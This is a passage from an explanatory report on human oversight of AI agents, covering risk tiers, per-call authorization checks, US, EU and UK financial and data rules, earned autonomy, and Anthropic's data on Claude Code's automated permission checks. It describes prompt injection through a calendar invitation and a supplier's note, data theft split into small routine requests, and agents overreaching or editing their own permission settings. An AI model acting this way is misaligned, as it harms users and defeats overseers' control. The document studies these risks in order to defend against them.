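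Assigning actions to tiers still takes a good deal of judgement. Bahidika describes T4 as covering "catastrophic or irreversible" actions and calls sending an email intrinsically irreversible, yet puts non-critical emails in T2. That placement is sensible, but it implies that stakes outweigh reversibility. T2 also needs a delay to work for email, because a user who is notified after the message has gone can't revoke it.

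Bahidika tried the scheme on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. The April 2026 copy held 1,449 incidents going back to 1983. Annotators had classified 214 of them in enough detail, using a system from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, and 177 of these had usable labels for both autonomy and harm.

Bahidika converted the autonomy labels to low, medium or high, and the harm labels to negligible (no harm), minor (a potential for harm), moderate (a near miss) or severe (actual tangible harm). Bahidika then used a fixed grid to assign each pair of ratings to a tier. All severe incidents went to T4 and all negligible ones to T1, so autonomy affected the tier only for minor and moderate incidents.

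There were 121 incidents in T1 (68 per cent), nine in T2, six in T3 and 41 in T4 (23 per cent). Bahidika argues that enforcing T4 would most plausibly have prevented or reduced the harm in the 26 of those 41 cases where the system had medium or high autonomy.

The pilot doesn't test the scheme as designed. Its grid uses the harm that occurred, whereas a firm has to choose a tier before it knows the outcome. An agent that wires $1 million to the right account by luck would be placed in T1. The grid also omits reversibility, which is half of the original scheme. Each incident gets a single label for autonomy, so the pilot doesn't compare actions within the same task.

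The argument about prevention has another inconsistency. The grid puts all 41 severe incidents in T4, but Bahidika then treats the 15 with low autonomy as T2, where a user would only have received a notification. The analysis also assumes perfect enforcement. Because the database contains only incidents, it can't show how many useful, harmless actions the same rules would have blocked.

Severe harm occurred in 15 of the 98 low-autonomy incidents (15 per cent), 11 of the 27 with medium autonomy (41 per cent) and 15 of the 52 with high autonomy (29 per cent). Reporting habits may explain some of this, but because the share was highest at medium autonomy, the figures give little support to a rule that tightens oversight with each step of autonomy.

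The annotators agreed reasonably well. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.58 to 0.77 for the resulting tiers, although one of the three pairs of annotators shared only eight incidents. These figures measure how consistently people labelled past events, and it is still unknown whether two managers would assign the same tier to a future action.

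### Checking whose authority the agent is using

A valid password or access token establishes which agent is making a request. It does not establish that the request belongs to the job someone gave the agent. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, therefore want a check at each tool call, made by something other than the model. How the check works depends on the risk:

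- Low-risk reads: the agent carries a narrow credential that covers only what the task needs, and the system logs each call.
- Medium-risk operations: the server or gateway that controls the data checks both the agent and the user it is acting for. At the brokerage, the server could refuse to release any account that doesn't belong to the client in the chat.
- High-risk actions: the person whose authority the agent is using must approve again. Surapani and colleagues put external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and software releases here.

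Their example of what can go wrong would apply to the meeting agent. A user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one calendar invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The model reads the invitation and the user's request as one stream of text, so it may follow both. Security researchers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its legitimate powers on behalf of someone who has no right to them.

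A check at each call can stop this without recognising the sentence as an attack. The checker refuses the request for salary records because the user gave the agent permission only to read the calendar. It also refuses the email, because the task didn't include sending anything.

If the system asks the user instead, a prompt that reads only "Allow this action?" doesn't show that the user would be letting the agent use their right to see salary records, at the suggestion of whoever wrote the invitation. Surapani and colleagues want the prompt to show the operation, the destination, the exact content, the type of data, the sources that influenced the request and the limits of the original task. The user should be able to approve once, narrow the permission, edit the details or refuse.

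That is a lot to read, but IMDA wants approval requests to be short. One solution is to start with the mismatch, in this case that the agent is trying to email salary data to an outsider when its task was to summarise meetings. Plain language also helps. Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy, for example, explains a complex command before asking for approval. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests organisations can also require the approver to write down a reason.

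### Small refunds that add up

The hardest cases for this view are actions that are harmless individually but serious together. Suppose a shop's agent can refund up to $50 without approval. It misreads a delivery promotion and refunds $40 to each of 1,000 customers. A manager would have reviewed a single refund of $40,000, but none of these refunds needs approval. A customer could exploit the same gap by asking for $50 back twelve times on a $600 purchase.

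Small error rates also add up. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, points out that if an agent succeeds on one run with probability p and its errors are independent, it succeeds k times in a row with a probability of only p^k. An agent that handles 99 per cent of refunds correctly would get 100 in a row right only about 37 per cent of the time. Errors with a common cause, like the misread promotion, can be worse because they happen together.

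Bahidika calls the problem "tier laundering" and gives an example of data theft in which an agent reads a file of passwords and then sends it out in 25 small requests, each of which looks routine. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a similar case in which hidden instructions in a supplier's note divert an agent partway through a task. The agent then asks to send a report to an auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so a person who sees only that request has no reason to refuse it.

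The usual reply is to add cumulative limits. A cap of $2,000 a day would stop the shop's agent after 50 of the mistaken refunds and cut the loss by 95 per cent. A separate cap of $200 per customer would stop the repeated claims after the fourth. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in IMDA's case studies, uses such a limit for payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything outside the authorised limits.

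A cap suits payroll because the company knows roughly what the total should be, but a cap alone wouldn't catch two employees receiving each other's salaries. Refunds are less predictable. If a product recall entitled 300 customers to $40 each, the $2,000 cap would leave 250 of them waiting for a manager. Small losses could also continue unnoticed. If genuine refunds come to $1,500 a day, mistakes worth another $400 a day could cost $12,000 over 30 days without reaching the cap.

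A more ambitious solution is to check the whole sequence. In Bahidika's proposed method, software gives each new action its normal tier and adds it to a record of recent actions. The software compares that record with known patterns of abuse and checks running totals, such as cost, changes made and sensitive files read. The action gets the highest tier that any of these checks produces. Bahidika has not tested the method. It also keeps separate totals for each session, so the customer with the $600 purchase could reset them by opening a new chat. To prevent this, the shop would also need to keep totals for each customer and each purchase.

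When the software escalates a sequence of actions, a reviewer still has to understand it. A full history contains the evidence but leaves the reviewer to work out which earlier steps matter. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* proposes a ledger that tracks what the agent did and where each file came from, without relying on the agent's own account. The ledger shows the reviewer the combined effect of approving the next step. Its designers acknowledge that a summary brings its own risks. One obvious risk is that a reviewer who trusts an incomplete summary may stop looking for what it leaves out.

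Sequence checks also take time. Surapani and colleagues estimate that checking task, source and timing may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, compared with microseconds for an ordinary permission check. At 100 milliseconds each, the operations agent's 200 calls would take an extra 20 seconds. That is very little compared with 100 minutes of human approvals, but it could matter in a live chat. It is less clear how often such checks would block legitimate work. Surapani and colleagues say studies almost always omit this figure.

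Limits on information are even harder to set. A shop can add up refunds in dollars, but there is no comparable total for what an agent can infer by combining a calendar, an inbox and a contact list. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security controls and found none that limits an agent's combined use of information to what its original task required.

### Where the two views agree and where they part

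Most organisations can use both approaches. IMDA does, and the World Economic Forum's register of consequential events puts action-level checkpoints inside a profile of the whole deployment. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, sorts its agents into five levels of agency. Agents at the lowest level get a light review, and those at the highest get a technical one. MSD is also building software that enforces policy while agents run, and wants it in place before enabling the higher levels. The class of the deployment thus determines which controls the agent needs, and those controls check its actions.

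Rules for actions can also change an agent's class. If the firm removed the operations agent's ability to delete records, its score on Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula would fall from 29.0 to 27.0, enough to move it out of the top tier. Unlike adding an approver, this takes away one of the agent's powers.

When a firm applies one level of oversight to everything an agent does, some actions get more oversight than they would if assessed singly, and others get less. The operations agent would need approval to read a log because it belongs to the top tier, while under Bahidika's scheme it could read the log freely. The meeting agent's low tier would let it send a summary to an attendee from another company, but Surapani and colleagues would require approval for an external message.

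Classification works better than action-level rules when the risk comes from scale. An action-level rule might reasonably let through a wrong answer about a $30 fee in one chat. If the brokerage agent gives the same answer to 10,000 clients, the errors total $300,000. An assessor who considers the agent's reach before launch can anticipate this. Someone also has to decide whether the firm should have the agent at all, who will answer for it and what tests it must pass, and those decisions apply to the agent as a whole.

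Overseeing single actions also requires knowing what each action does. That is fairly easy when an agent uses separate tools for reading, editing and deleting. But some agents operate a computer by clicking and typing, and one click may open a menu while the next confirms a payment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that policies are harder to enforce on such agents than on those with structured tools. A firm that can't reliably tell the clicks apart has to restrict the agent to defined tools or supervise the whole session as strictly as its most dangerous click would require.

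## The view that legal duties set the minimum, whatever the risk score

Risk tiers and action-level rules both let the firm decide how much harm it is willing to risk. A committee chooses the cut-off for the top tier and a manager chooses the refund limit, and both have budgets to meet. Some would instead have the firm start by working out its legal duties to its clients and setting the oversight those duties require. The firm could then use its own risk estimates to add oversight, but not to go below that minimum.

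The earlier cost model shows why this view is attractive. With errors in 2 per cent of client replies, reviewing a reply saved $6 and cost $3. If a better model cut the error rate to 0.5 per cent, each review would save $1.50 and still cost $3, so the calculation would favour dropping review. The firm would keep the $3, but the clients who got the remaining wrong answers would bear the losses. They never agreed to that exchange, and correct answers to thousands of other clients don't help them. The firm also supplies every number in the calculation and gains from optimistic ones.

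Adding the expected fine to the loss in a firm's risk calculation treats the legal duty as just another cost. If the regulator rarely inspects, the expected fine is low, and the firm might conclude that breaking the rule is cheaper than following it, which is what the rule was meant to prevent. A common minimum also protects careful firms from competitors who would save money by cutting review.

However, the law is usually stricter about conduct than about supervision. A US broker's messages to clients must not be misleading, but the broker has a good deal of freedom to decide which ones a supervisor reads.

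### What US brokers must approve before use

FINRA's Rule 2210, *Communications with the Public*, sorts written messages by audience. A message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within any 30 calendar days is a "retail communication", and one that reaches 25 or fewer is "correspondence". Retail investors are everyone except institutions, whether or not they have an account with the firm. Messages that go only to institutions form a third category.

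A registered principal, meaning a supervisor with the right FINRA qualification, must approve a retail communication before the firm uses it. This requirement has exceptions for posts in interactive online forums and for material that neither makes a financial or investment recommendation nor promotes the firm's products or services. In its FAQ on the rule, FINRA says that a purely factual explanation of a retirement account, for example, needs no prior approval.

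The firm can supervise that kind of material in the same way as correspondence, under FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, or Rule 3110. The firm needs written procedures for reviewing messages about its securities business. The review must identify complaints, instructions, messages about client money and securities, and messages on any subject that other rules require someone to review. Beyond that, the firm decides how much to read according to risk. If it doesn't review every message before it is sent, it must train staff in its procedures, document the training and check that staff follow the procedures. A principal can delegate parts of the review to unregistered staff but remains responsible for it.

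The content standards apply to every category. Messages must be fair and balanced and can't leave out a material fact if the omission would mislead. A false answer about a withdrawal penalty can therefore breach Rule 2210 even if the firm followed its review procedure.

Firms also have to keep records. For a retail communication, these include a copy, the dates of first and last use, and the name of the principal who approved it. If nobody approved it in advance, the firm must record who prepared or distributed it. For correspondence, the firm must be able to identify the preparer and any reviewer. The record of a review must show who did it, when, what they reviewed and what the firm did about any significant problem. Under Rule 3110, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review".

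These requirements were designed for messages written by people. When an agent writes the message, a firm could record the agent, the model version and the employee responsible for the agent. In its annual oversight report, FINRA (2025) similarly suggests storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version was in use at the time, though the report creates no new legal requirements.

Legal duties also apply to the work of the other two example agents. At a brokerage, a meeting summary that discusses the securities business and circulates among staff is probably an internal communication. Rule 3110 requires procedures for identifying internal communications that need review, and firms have to retain them. These duties are separate from any law on recording the meeting, and they apply even though the meeting agent had the lowest score of the three. If the operations agent deleted archived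 client messages, the firm would lose records it is legally required to keep, whether or not any customer noticed.

Amendments to Regulation S-P, a US privacy rule, also require brokerages to have a programme for detecting and responding to unauthorised access to client information, and for notifying the people affected. The larger firms had to comply by December 2025 and the rest by June 2026. If the brokerage agent showed one client another's account, the firm might have to notify the client whose account was shown, as well as correct the error in the chat.

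### Where a chatbot's replies fall

According to FINRA's published answers, a chatbot's messages can fall into any of the three categories, depending on their nature and how many people receive them. A private reply about one client's balance is correspondence. If the agent sends the same paragraph promoting a fund to 26 clients in a month, it looks like a retail communication, which a principal should have approved before the first client saw it.

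The 25-person line is hard to apply in a live chat. Suppose four clients a day ask about the same fund. The agent passes the limit on the seventh day, after 24 clients have received the answer in the first six. The rule's definitions also don't make clear whether 28 differently worded answers are one communication or 28. A cautious firm can avoid the problem by having a principal approve standard wording once, in advance, and making the agent use it whenever the question comes up.

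FINRA has acknowledged the difficulty, and its *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (July 2026) proposes to end the general requirement for a principal to approve retail communications before use. Each firm would instead set out in writing which kinds need prior approval, based on factors such as the product's complexity, whether the message makes a recommendation or includes performance figures, how the firm distributes it, and any past problems. The content standards would stay the same, and research reports for retail investors would still need prior approval.

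One proposed factor, the preparer's qualifications and experience, is hard to apply to software. For AI-generated messages, FINRA suggests that firms consider the qualifications of the people who supervise, validate or review the tool. FINRA also asked how firms should supervise and keep records of short automatic messages, such as account balances and order updates, which make up much of what the brokerage agent would send. Comments closed on 11 September. A change to the rule also needs approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and prior approval is still required until then.

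Another change to Rule 2210, which the SEC already approved in October, lets brokers present projected performance and targeted returns. The rule had mostly banned both. As Almazora reported in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (2026), a firm using the exception must have policies for matching projections to their audience, explain the assumptions and risks, and record the source of the figures. FINRA said the exception generally wouldn't cover messages to the general retail public. A chat window open to every client is therefore a poor place for projections, unless the firm can restrict them to suitable investors.

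FINRA has said less about agents specifically. Its oversight report lists their risks, including acting beyond the user's intended authority and taking steps that are hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where to put a person in the loop, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict them, but it sets no threshold for human approval. The next edition, for 2027, also covers agents. In December, Almazora (2026) reported in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that FINRA wanted brokerages to tighten their controls on AI.

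### The European Union's two sets of rules

In the European Union, the duties depend on what the agent does and whom it affects. The AI Act has no legal category for agents, so *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) advises companies to start by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, rather than by classifying its architecture.

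The Act reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" uses, most of which are listed in Annex III. In consumer finance, the list covers assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Answering a customer's routine question about a fee or a delivery date isn't on the list. The same agent could become part of a high-risk system if the firm used it in a listed decision, for example to question a client about income and pass a credit rating to the lending team.

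This classification can differ sharply from a technical risk score. The operations agent scored highest of the three examples, but editing software and databases is not in itself a listed use. According to Nannini and colleagues, coding agents mainly face transparency duties and, where the code goes into digital products, a separate cybersecurity law. An agent that can destroy a live database could therefore face lighter duties under the AI Act than a chatbot that helps to assess loans.

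Article 14 sets the standard for human oversight of high-risk systems. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
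- intervene or stop it safely.

Article 14 requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The one exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under a separate article, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

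Nannini and colleagues argue that reviewing an irreversible action afterwards can be insufficient. If a loan system rejects an application and the applicant loses the house they were buying, a reviewer who changes the decision a week later can't get the house back. On this reading, Article 14 requires an earlier check for some decisions, though it never mentions prior approval for them.

That is an interpretation, and regulators may settle on a looser one. Nannini and colleagues note that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and the technical standard for human oversight was still a working draft. They also conclude that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Few firms could confidently rule out such drift in an agent that adapts its plans as it works.

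The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted this year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, has applied since August 2026. A bank that followed only the AI Act could therefore run a credit agent for another year without meeting Article 14, although a wrong refusal would hurt an applicant just as much during the delay as after it.

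Data protection law fills part of that gap. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as the refusal of an online credit application. A firm can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the firm must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

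A decision remains subject to Article 22 if human sign-off is only a formality. Guidance from European data protection authorities requires meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. A bank can't assume that a loan officer's signature is enough if the officer almost always follows the score.

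### The UK's focus on responsible managers

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) places most emphasis on who is accountable for the agent. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported in November that the regulator had reminded firms using agents that the business and its senior managers remain responsible for meeting their obligations. The FCA can hold senior managers personally accountable for the areas they run, which gives them a strong reason to ask for evidence before approving an agent. Under the reminder, firms decide what form the oversight takes.

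It is less clear whether those managers can control what they answer for. The Mills Review, the FCA's 2026 study of AI's long-term effects on retail financial services, said the regulator might be unable to find a party responsible for the outcomes of AI decisions. It also questioned whether the people formally in charge could exercise "meaningful human control".

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, quote that passage and extend its argument. Financial regulation assumes that a firm can foresee and control the risks of its activities. A brokerage that buys an agent may be unable to do either. The model's developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how the brokerage will use it, and the supplier that adapts the model knows something about both. Commercial secrecy can keep the brokerage from learning what they know. Some risks appear only when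 the parts of the system start working together.

Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible but extend regulation to developers and suppliers. That seems fair when a supplier hides a known fault. The proposal gives less reason to excuse a brokerage that connected an agent to client accounts without testing it, since the brokerage chose the agent, its tools and its audience.

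### One agent, three replies

Suppose the brokerage serves clients in the United States and the EU, and its agent sends the three replies below on the same morning.

| Reply (invented) | Main US duty | Main EU duty | Oversight that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The $75 charge is our fee for moving your account to another broker." | Accurate and not misleading; supervised like correspondence | Disclosure that the client is dealing with AI; lawful use of account data | Automated check against the fee list, then review of a sample |
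| "You should move your cash into our income fund." | Regulation Best Interest, plus principal approval if the message is a retail communication | Suitability rules for investment advice | Block the reply and pass the client to a licensed adviser |
| "We have rejected your claim for a refund of $2,000." | Procedures to capture, acknowledge and respond to written complaints | Possible right to human intervention | A person decides before any refusal goes out |

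The three replies come from one agent with the same tools, so a deployment tier treats them alike. A rule that sorts actions by tool would too, because each reply is a message to a client. They differ only in content, which the firm doesn't know until the agent has written it.

The fee explanation needs the least oversight. It neither recommends nor promotes anything, so the firm doesn't need a principal's approval even if the same words reach thousands of clients. The explanation still has to be right, and software can compare the amount with the official fee list before the reply goes out. This is cheaper and probably more reliable than relying on a person's memory. Reviewers can then check a sample of replies for errors the software can't detect, such as accurately stating one fee when the client asked about another.

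Recommending a fund adds another set of duties. FINRA notes that Regulation Best Interest, the SEC's conduct rule for brokers, applies when a firm uses AI to recommend a security or investment strategy to a retail customer. The firm needs a reasonable basis to believe the recommendation is in that customer's best interest. In the EU, a law called MiFID II requires a firm giving investment advice to know enough about the client's finances, experience and goals to judge whether the fund is suitable. Neither law specifically requires a person to approve every recommendation. But the brokerage agent sees only balances, holdings and personal details, so it probably lacks the information to meet either standard. Blocking recommendations is the simplest way for the firm to comply.

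The filter that blocks recommendations has to recognise them even when they don't contain the words "you should". "Many clients with your balance hold this fund" could have the same effect. If the agent drafts 100 recommendations a day and the filter misses 2 per cent, two clients a day get unvetted investment advice, or about 500 in a year of 250 working days. The firm therefore needs reviewers to check the replies that the filter allowed for missed recommendations.

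Refusing the $2,000 claim can trigger legal duties, even though the refusal might look like a routine service message. If the client has complained in writing, Rule 3110 requires procedures to capture, acknowledge and respond to the complaint, but it doesn't require a person to make the decision. In the EU, Article 22 could apply if the agent decides alone and the refusal affects the client's contractual rights or has a similarly serious effect. Whether $2,000 is serious enough may depend on the client's circumstances, which is another reason to involve a person.

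A sensible compromise is to treat approvals and refusals differently, because the firm bears the cost of most wrong approvals, while the client bears the cost of a wrong refusal. The agent could gather the documents and recommend paying clearly valid claims, which staff could pay quickly. A trained employee with the power to overrule the agent would consider every proposed refusal. If the agent handles 50 claims a day and proposes refusing 15, the employee reviews 15 instead of 50.

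### Human rules at machine speed

Rules designed for human staff take much more staff time to follow at an agent's volume. If an agent sends 2,000 replies a day and a principal needs one minute to read each, reviewing a single day's replies would take more than 33 hours. In *Matt Collins Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Collins points to the same mismatch between the volume of content and the number of compliance staff. Collins supports a risk-based approach but asks FINRA to explain how firms should document it.

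Rule 3110 allows sampling, but a random sample can find a rare error too late. Suppose the same mistake appears in two of each day's 2,000 replies, and a principal reads a random 5 per cent. The chance of seeing the mistake is about 10 per cent on any one day and 87 per cent over 20 working days, but by then 40 clients have received the wrong answer. Reed and colleagues go further and argue that retrospective supervision becomes ineffective at managing risk when the AI is autonomous. Their claim is too broad for errors a firm can correct, such as a misquoted fee it can refund, but it holds for a client who has already withdrawn their pension.

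Software could read all 2,000 replies and send the suspicious ones to a principal. FINRA accepts AI tools as part of a firm's supervisory system if the firm vets, tests and monitors them, but it is less clear how much of the review the tools can do. Rule 3110 requires a registered principal to review correspondence and allows delegation to other "persons", a word that doesn't obviously include a model. Using software to choose what the principal reads seems legally safer than letting it clear messages on its own.

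Formal approval can also miss errors, even when people write the material. Between 2023 and 2025, FINRA staff examined 177,399 retail communications that firms had to file. A principal had to approve each one before filing, but staff still found that 24 per cent of the 4,501 filed before first use broke the rules in some way, as did 10 per cent of the 172,898 filed after first use.

These figures show that a principal's signature is weak evidence that a message complies, but they don't show that approval is useless. "Noncompliant" includes technical faults, and nobody counted the bad drafts that principals stopped before filing. The higher failure rate among early filings also doesn't mean that checking sooner makes matters worse, because new firms must file early, and they accounted for 889 of the roughly 1,080 failures in that group. Research on how carefully people check machines' work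 gives further reason to doubt that a signature shows compliance.

Pre-approving standard wording carries a related risk, because one mistake by the principal reaches every client who asks. An established firm generally has 10 business days after first using material that promotes a particular mutual fund to file it with FINRA. In 2025, FINRA staff took an average of 15 more business days to review such filings. If four clients a day received a faulty paragraph, it could reach 100 people before FINRA objected. In the meantime, the firm would need to monitor complaints and unusual client behaviour rather than treat the approval as final.

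Gupta, a specialist in model risk, argues in *Sarthak Gupta Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* that the debate should be about whether a firm can demonstrate control over the system that produces the messages, not about the choice between prior approval and risk-based supervision. At the brokerage, this could mean testing the agent on several hundred known questions whenever the model changes, proving that the recommendation filter works, and showing that staff can switch the agent off. Such evidence suits the volume of messages an agent produces better than signed approvals do, because one failed test can prevent thousands of bad replies. The firm would still owe every client a correct answer, including clients whose questions were not in the test.

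## The view that oversight should loosen as an agent proves reliable

Test results and operating records can also justify less oversight. On this view, an organisation supervises a new agent closely and relaxes its checks as evidence of good performance builds up, as a manager stops reading a new employee's routine letters after a few months. Legal duties still apply, so a US broker can't skip a principal's approval just because its agent has a clean record. Where the law leaves a choice, the organisation would give the record more weight than a committee's estimate.

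The strongest argument for this view is that fixed approval rules waste attention. In the earlier example, approving 200 actions took an engineer 100 minutes. If the agent does that much every day and makes one mistake in 1,000 actions, the engineer sees one mistake a week. In the same 100 minutes a day, the engineer would see ten mistakes from a new agent that errs once in 20 actions. Someone who sees 999 correct requests for every bad one also has little reason to stay alert.

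Evidence from use is also better than a guess made before launch. The earlier cost model used an assumed error rate of 1 in 200 for the operations agent's production changes. With the other figures unchanged, reviewing those changes costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below 1 in 2,000. Nobody can know in advance whether a particular agent will do that well. Testing helps, but the World Economic Forum acknowledges that a test environment can't fully reproduce live conditions, where tools fail, information is missing and users change their behaviour.

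### How an agent earns more freedom

Researchers, AI companies and public bodies endorsed this principle in a consensus published after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They want developers to use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, so that the agent earns its autonomy instead of receiving it by default. Monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted checks could then replace some approvals, depending on how risky and reversible each action is. The group acknowledged that regulation has not yet caught up with this approach.

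The World Economic Forum's profile applies this principle through promotion gates. An agent starts with limited permissions and enforced checkpoints. Before launch, its team decides what would justify more freedom, such as accuracy above a threshold or results that compare well with human performance. Once the agent has met that standard in tests and been stable in live use, the person accountable for the risk decides whether to approve the change. The gates can also tighten after incidents.

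The Forum leaves the thresholds to each organisation. For the operations agent, a first gate might require 300 consecutive proposals that an engineer checked and found correct. The agent could then edit test copies without approval, but would still need a person's approval to change the live system. The team should count all the agent's proposals, including those the engineer rejected. If it counted only errors that reached the live system, a careful engineer could make a poor agent look ready for promotion.

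GovTech, the Singapore agency that builds digital government services, introduced coding assistants in stages. According to Rajah & Tann, it first limited them to its own employees and low-risk systems and barred connections to external tools. Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging and monitoring, prepared a safe way to connect approved tools, and tested its safeguards against attacks. It also fixed technical problems and reduced the mental load on the people approving actions.

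This differs slightly from rewarding an agent for good behaviour, because GovTech was waiting for its own controls to be ready as well as learning how the assistants performed. That is sensible, since a reliable agent can still do damage if nobody can see or stop its mistakes. In GovInsider's *Governments spent years classifying data. Now they need to classify codes too*, GovTech's technology chief, Chang, put most Singapore agencies at level 2, where they are still experimenting with coding assistants, on a five-level scale that ends with a self-operating system.

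Other developers have kept approvals in place. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing with three levels of autonomy: "assist", "approve" and "autopilot". Its developers use "approve" as the default and have not moved any class of action to "autopilot". The agent can edit files in the user's project freely, but it needs permission to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, where it could otherwise change its own permission settings. Any scheme of earned autonomy needs a similar safeguard to prevent an agent from raising its own level of autonomy.

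### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people relax oversight in everyday use. The researchers followed whole sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API. The API sample covered many more kinds of work, but the researchers couldn't link the calls into sessions. For privacy reasons they couldn't inspect the underlying data themselves, so they had Claude estimate how risky each call was and whether a person was involved.

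At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

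Anthropic interprets the difference between beginners and experienced users as a change in how they supervise. Beginners approve each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence of careful monitoring. Only 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The difference may also partly reflect who reaches 750 sessions, since these users may attempt harder work and liked the product enough to keep using it.

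In the sample of tool calls, 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible and 73 per cent appeared to involve a person. The 73 per cent figure is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. People appeared to play some part in 67 per cent of calls on highly complex tasks, compared with 87 per cent on the simplest.

The low share of irreversible actions, which still amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample, is less reassuring for some agents than for others. Almost half the calls were for software engineering, where programmers can usually test an agent's work before releasing it. But the study's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and by that standard nearly every reply from the brokerage agent would count.

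Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would rather regulators focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when necessary. The agent can help by stopping to ask questions, which Claude Code did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if customers use it with fewer interruptions, but its argument is reasonable for work that people can pause and correct. It is weaker when damage can happen before anyone can intervene. The study also didn't compare how much harm occurred with and without auto-approval. Its closest evidence is that Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the success rate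 doesn't measure harm, because an agent can complete a task and still delete something it shouldn't have.

### Replacing the approver with software

An organisation can stop asking a person to approve an agent's actions and still have them checked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a feature that hands many approvals to a second model. Users had been accepting 93 per cent of permission prompts, and the company was concerned that they had stopped paying attention. Read-only actions and edits inside the user's project skip this check. The second model reviews most other actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or outside what the user authorised.

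Anthropic tested the check on actions from its employees' sessions. The deployed version wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, or about 40. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent overreached. If the operations agent attempted 12 such actions a year, about two would get through.

The second rate is very uncertain because it rests on about nine misses, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The sample also contains only cases that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it can't show how the check performs on dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic considers the feature a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all prompts, but says it could be a step backwards for those who review every action carefully. It warns against using the feature as a direct replacement for careful human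 review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Anthropic's more recent *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. It also describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

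The check missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Requiring their approval in addition to the check would therefore have added less than one percentage point to the share caught. But the testers were working on unfamiliar code that wasn't their own. An engineer responsible for a live database has more to lose and may read more carefully.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

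These results make a good case for using the automated check on routine coding, especially where the alternative is a person clicking through hundreds of prompts. They don't justify letting the check approve the operations agent's riskiest changes, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. People may also pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, although they may have disliked many of those plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

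### How many error-free runs are enough

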